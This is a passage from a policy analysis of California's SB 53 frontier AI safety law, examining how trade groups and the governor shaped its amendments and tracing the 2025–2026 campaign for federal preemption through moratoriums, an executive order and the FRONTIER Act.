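The final text closely follows the trade groups' requests on definitions and disclosure rules, so their letters are good evidence of influence over those sections. The letters are poor evidence of influence over the audits and the revenue threshold, because the coalition dated its first letter July 12, four days before the committee added either provision. The coalition also opposed thresholds based on developer size, so it had not publicly asked for a higher revenue threshold. Gizmodo, citing Politico, reported that the lighter duties for companies below $500 million came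 partly "at the behest of the tech industry", but did not name the companies or groups responsible. The printed letters also don't mention the ban on local rules, which applies only to city and county regulation of how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

The one clear sign of an individual developer's influence is the privacy committee's original $100 million figure, which the committee took from a transparency proposal Anthropic published on July 7. Anthropic's later support letter refers to the confidential summaries introduced in September, so the company endorsed the bill after legislators had softened it, but this doesn't show that Anthropic asked them to. The other large developers said nothing publicly at the hearing. When Diane Dixon, the committee's vice chair, remarked that Wiener had met with them, he seemed to agree but said he could not speak for them.

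Cost is a weaker explanation. The state Department of Justice had estimated it would need eight more staff and about $2 million a year to carry out the July version. But the September text moved much of that work to the Office of Emergency Services, where staff thought it might also cost in the low millions of dollars.

The governor's office was probably the decisive influence on the amendments, although this is an inference. SB 53 had drawn only one no vote before September, so Wiener had little need to win more support in the Legislature. He did need Newsom's signature, and Lawfare likewise attributes the bill's success to the lesson of the SB 1047 veto. The concessions did not win over the trade groups. CalChamber said at the September hearing that it remained opposed unless the bill was amended, and the lobbyists for CCIA, TechNet and Chamber of Progress endorsed its comments.

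Newsom's veto message does not explain the particular concessions, though. In the passages the committee printed, he criticised SB 1047 for covering only the most expensive models, and a higher revenue threshold does not address that complaint. He did not object to audits in those passages, and his own working group's report supported them. His staff may have raised new concerns over the summer, or Wiener may have dropped the audits because they resembled part of the bill Newsom had vetoed. The trade groups could have contributed to either decision, since they had publicly urged Newsom to veto SB 1047 the year before.

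## The campaign for federal preemption

The trade groups lost the vote in Sacramento, but Congress could still override SB 53. After Newsom signed the bill, CCIA and TechNet both called for federal preemption, in which federal law displaces state law, though their requests differed slightly. Chamber of Progress has no known public statement on the subject from that period. As of early December 2026, Congress had not preempted SB 53, and the main AI safety bills before it would let states keep stronger rules.

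### Floors, ceilings and moratoriums

The US Constitution makes valid federal law supreme over state law. Congress can specify which state laws a federal law overrides, but courts will set aside a conflicting state law even when Congress hasn't done so. A federal floor sets a minimum that states can exceed, while a federal ceiling forbids stricter state rules. A moratorium suspends state rules, sometimes without putting a federal rule in their place.

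SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. A federal law on the same subject could change that deadline in California, depending on the kind of law Congress passed.

| Federal law | Deadline for a developer in California |
|---|---|
| 30-day floor | 15 days, because California may be stricter |
| 30-day ceiling | 30 days |
| Moratorium with no federal reporting rule | None |

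A federal ceiling can still be strict. If Congress required reports within 72 hours and barred states from requiring more, developers would have to report sooner than SB 53 requires. But California could not later shorten the deadline to 48 hours if 72 hours proved too slow.

### The moratorium of mid-2025

In mid-2025, Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a large budget package. Opponents' objections included its uncertain effect on federal broadband grants. The Center for American Progress (2025), a left-leaning think tank, reports that senators arrived at a five-year compromise co-sponsored by Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. Blackburn then withdrew her support, saying the amendment could let large technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". On July 1, the Senate voted 99–1 to drop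 the moratorium.

In an undated statement that seems to refer to this compromise, TechNet applauded Blackburn and Senator Ted Cruz for agreeing to pause state legislation on AI model development while Congress worked on a national framework. Wiener added the disclosure rules to SB 53 a week after the Senate vote, so TechNet was probably trying to stop such state rules before it had seen his.

### California's terms

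California's governor was open to a national standard. Newsom (2025) wrote in *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* that if Washington adopted standards that "maintain or exceed" the bill's protections, the state would need to align its rules with them to spare businesses duplicate or conflicting demands. He asked the Legislature to make any further changes while "maintaining the high bar established by SB 53". This is a reasonable answer to companies that want a single set of rules, but it offers nothing to those that want weaker ones. The message is also only a statement of intent, and it does not bind the Legislature or the governor who succeeds Newsom in January 2027.

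SB 53 lets California accept compliance with federal incident-reporting rules in place of its own. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting requirements are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. If a developer tells the office that it will follow the designated rules, the state will treat the developer as complying with California's requirements, even if it reports only to the federal government. If the developer breaks the federal rules, it also violates SB 53.

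A federal 72-hour reporting deadline would probably qualify if the federal rules covered the same incidents, but a 30-day deadline probably would not. This route does not cover frontier AI frameworks, transparency reports or whistleblower protection. A developer that wanted California to accept a federal framework in place of its own would need a new state law or federal preemption.

### Are the state laws a patchwork?

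The main argument for preemption is that companies cannot reasonably follow 50 different sets of rules. CCIA made an early version of this argument in its October 2025 comparison of SB 53 with New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul had not yet signed. It warned that companies "may face a medley of compliance burdens" but did not ask Congress to step in. The table shows the main differences between the two measures at the time.

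| | SB 53 | RAISE Act as passed |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations |
| Deaths or serious injuries in the definition of severe harm | More than 50 | 100 or more |
| Safeguards | Company follows its own framework | Company must prevent unreasonable risks of critical harm |

New York's harm threshold of 100 casualties covers fewer disasters than California's, which starts just above 50, although CCIA called New York's "more stringent". The most important difference is that SB 53 lets a company decide which safeguards are adequate, while the RAISE Act as passed would have let the state challenge that judgement.

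A developer can obey both laws despite these differences. If it reports every incident within 72 hours, it also meets California's deadline. Its lawyers would still have to check each incident against two definitions and send reports to two states, but that is a modest cost for a company that can afford to train a frontier model.

The gap then narrowed without action by Congress. Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it much closer to SB 53. The amendments cut the maximum penalty to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones but kept the 72-hour deadline.

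Illinois has since added a larger difference by requiring independent audits of certain large frontier developers (Jones, 2026, *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*). The audits are an additional expense, but here too a company can comply with both the Illinois requirement and SB 53.

The patchwork argument is stronger for other kinds of AI and internet law than for SB 53. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that CCIA's chief executive, Matt Schruers, gave an example at a Washington panel on December 1, 2026: laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data they could use to do it. Those requirements conflict, but they have nothing to do with SB 53. Schruers also said that inconsistent rules burden smaller businesses most, but few of those businesses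 will ever train a model large enough for SB 53 to apply.

### The defence bill and CCIA's $600 billion

By late November 2025, supporters of preemption in Congress hoped to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. On November 28, CCIA endorsed the idea in an article by its chief economist, Trevor Wagener. CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) called on Congress to override "discriminatory" state AI rules, meaning those that single out AI, and estimated that this would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035.

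The estimate is not credible. Most of it, $561 billion, is extra tax revenue from economic growth. Wagener took a forecast from the Penn Wharton Budget Model that AI would raise US output by 1.5 percent by 2035 and applied the usual federal tax share of 17.3 percent to the gain. But that forecast covers AI's entire effect on output, and Wagener compared it with a baseline that leaves the gain out. He in effect assumed that state laws would eliminate the whole gain without preemption. If preemption accounted for a tenth of the gain, the extra revenue would be about $56 billion. In another, undated version of the analysis, Wagener put the total benefit at no more than $269 billion.

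The article also counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, but its data ran only to July 10, so the count excludes SB 53. Its examples of harm mostly concern businesses that use AI tools in several states, such as consultants and accountants, and SB 53 places no duties on these businesses.

TechNet made a more limited request at around the same time. Its undated statement *Get the Facts*, which cites sources from November 2025, asked for a "unified federal AI framework that includes carefully crafted preemption provisions". It said states would keep their child-safety, privacy and consumer-protection laws and could still regulate harmful uses of AI within their borders. SB 53 does not fit easily into any of those categories, because it regulates how developers manage the risks of their own models. TechNet did not name the law, but a federal statute along these lines would probably have displaced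 much of it.

House Republicans failed to get the moratorium into the defence bill, according to Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws*. A general ban on enforcing state AI laws would have suspended SB 53's main duties at about the time they took effect.

On January 28, CCIA again asked for preemption by signing a coalition letter to Congress, Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026). The letter called for temporary preemption while Congress worked out a national framework. It objected that a few states could end up setting "de facto national standards", a description that fits California well. TechNet and Chamber of Progress did not sign.

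The letter also said that preemption would not leave AI unregulated, because existing laws would continue to apply. This offered little reassurance about catastrophic risk, since no federal statute required developers to publish a safety framework or report a critical incident. If the pause had covered SB 53, those duties would have become voluntary again until Congress acted.

### The executive order

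With Congress unwilling to act, President Trump signed an executive order on state AI laws on December 11, 2025. Congress can override state laws by passing legislation, but a president generally cannot do so alone, as LawAI, a legal research group, explained in a commentary on a draft of the order. The order therefore left SB 53 in force.

Jenner & Block's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws* lists three ways the executive order let federal agencies put pressure on states. The Attorney General was to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, the Commerce Department was to identify "onerous" ones within 90 days, and agencies were to consider restricting grants to states that had them. The grants included some of the money from a federal broadband programme. California could lose funding under such restrictions and still enforce SB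 53.

A lawsuit could do more, but only if the government won. The order suggested two grounds for suing: federal preemption and the Commerce Clause, which limits how far states may burden trade between them. Preemption is difficult to argue against SB 53 while there is no federal law on frontier AI for it to conflict with. A Commerce Clause challenge would have to account for SB 53 applying the same rules to developers inside and outside California. Jung (2026), in a commentary for the Washington Legal Foundation, reports that the Justice Department has intervened against Colorado's AI law. A ruling against that law would not by itself suspend SB 53.

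TechNet welcomed the order as "an important step" but said Congress also needed to act. Its president, Linda Moore, wanted "a strong federal standard" and said states would "still play a vital role".

### From a ceiling to a floor

On March 20, 2026, the White House asked Congress for a national AI standard. According to the National Governors Association's *In Summary*, the White House framework proposed that states should not regulate AI development but could keep general laws on fraud and on protecting children and consumers. If Congress had enacted this, it would have preempted most of SB 53. TechNet responded by calling for a risk-based federal framework that "avoids a patchwork of conflicting state laws", with technical standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. CCIA praised the administration's urgency and warned against an "overly restrictive approach", but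 its statement did not mention preemption.

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, put forward a draft called the Great American AI Act, which would have preempted state laws on AI model development for three years. *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, said this could cover the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, Trahan's office said the draft would override a different California law, on disclosing summaries of training data. The draft's effect on SB 53 was open to dispute. TechNet said the draft should advance a "long-overdue conversation", a supportive statement but not an endorsement.

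The two representatives removed most of the doubt in July, when they introduced the frontier safety part of the draft as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office named SB 53 as one of the laws the clause was aimed at, though the word "new" left some room to argue that SB 53 would survive because it was already in force. California's whistleblower rules might have survived, because the clause did not list that subject.

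This was close to the federal limit on state regulation that industry had wanted, but it came with rules developers had avoided in California. Large developers would have needed an independent audit every year. All frontier developers would have had to report the theft of model weights, whether or not anyone was hurt. Fines could have reached $1 million per violation per day, and the Commerce Secretary could have suspended a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

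Although the bill used the same compute threshold as SB 53, it was weaker in one important way: the summary describes a power for officials to raise the threshold but none to lower it. The ban on new state obligations could also have prevented California from extending its rules to the powerful models that now fall below the threshold.

TechNet responded that America needed a federal framework for evaluating national security risks, and called the June draft "a constructive starting point". Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) observed that CCIA was not among the nine organisations that Trahan's office quoted in support of the bill.

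Safety and consumer groups wanted federal rules to set a minimum standard that states could exceed. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other organisations, including SB 53's co-sponsor Encode, asked Congress for this in a September letter to Senate leaders. On November 19, after Democrats had won control of both chambers in the midterm elections, Trahan published a revised outline that made the FRONTIER Act's standards a minimum for states rather than a maximum. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. According to LegiScan, the July bill had not moved beyond its referral to two House committees. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January.

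Two more proposals appeared at the start of December. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan House draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that neither these proposals nor the revised FRONTIER Act would preempt stronger state laws. SB 53 would therefore survive wherever it is stricter than the federal rules. CCIA, TechNet and Chamber of Progress have no known public response to the two newest proposals.

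Schruers came close to addressing the question at the December 1 panel. According to Keith, he said that "preemption for its own sake is not really an objective" and that what mattered was whether the country had "a harmonized national approach". A federal minimum standard would not guarantee one, because states could still add requirements. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, replied that a federal law matching the strongest state protections could provide a common standard anyway. This is plausible for frontier AI, where only a few states have acted and their laws are similar, but it would require CCIA to accept federal rules at least as strict as Illinois's.

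CCIA has softened its tone, at least on audits. In October 2025 it wrote that an audit requirement would bring "inflexible compliance costs without increasing safety". Schruers told the panel that lawmakers first had to define what an audit would measure, and suggested using international standards. Frontier developers may get an answer soon, because a White House task force has told them to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, 2026. That is three years before audits would have begun under the requirement that legislators removed from SB 53.
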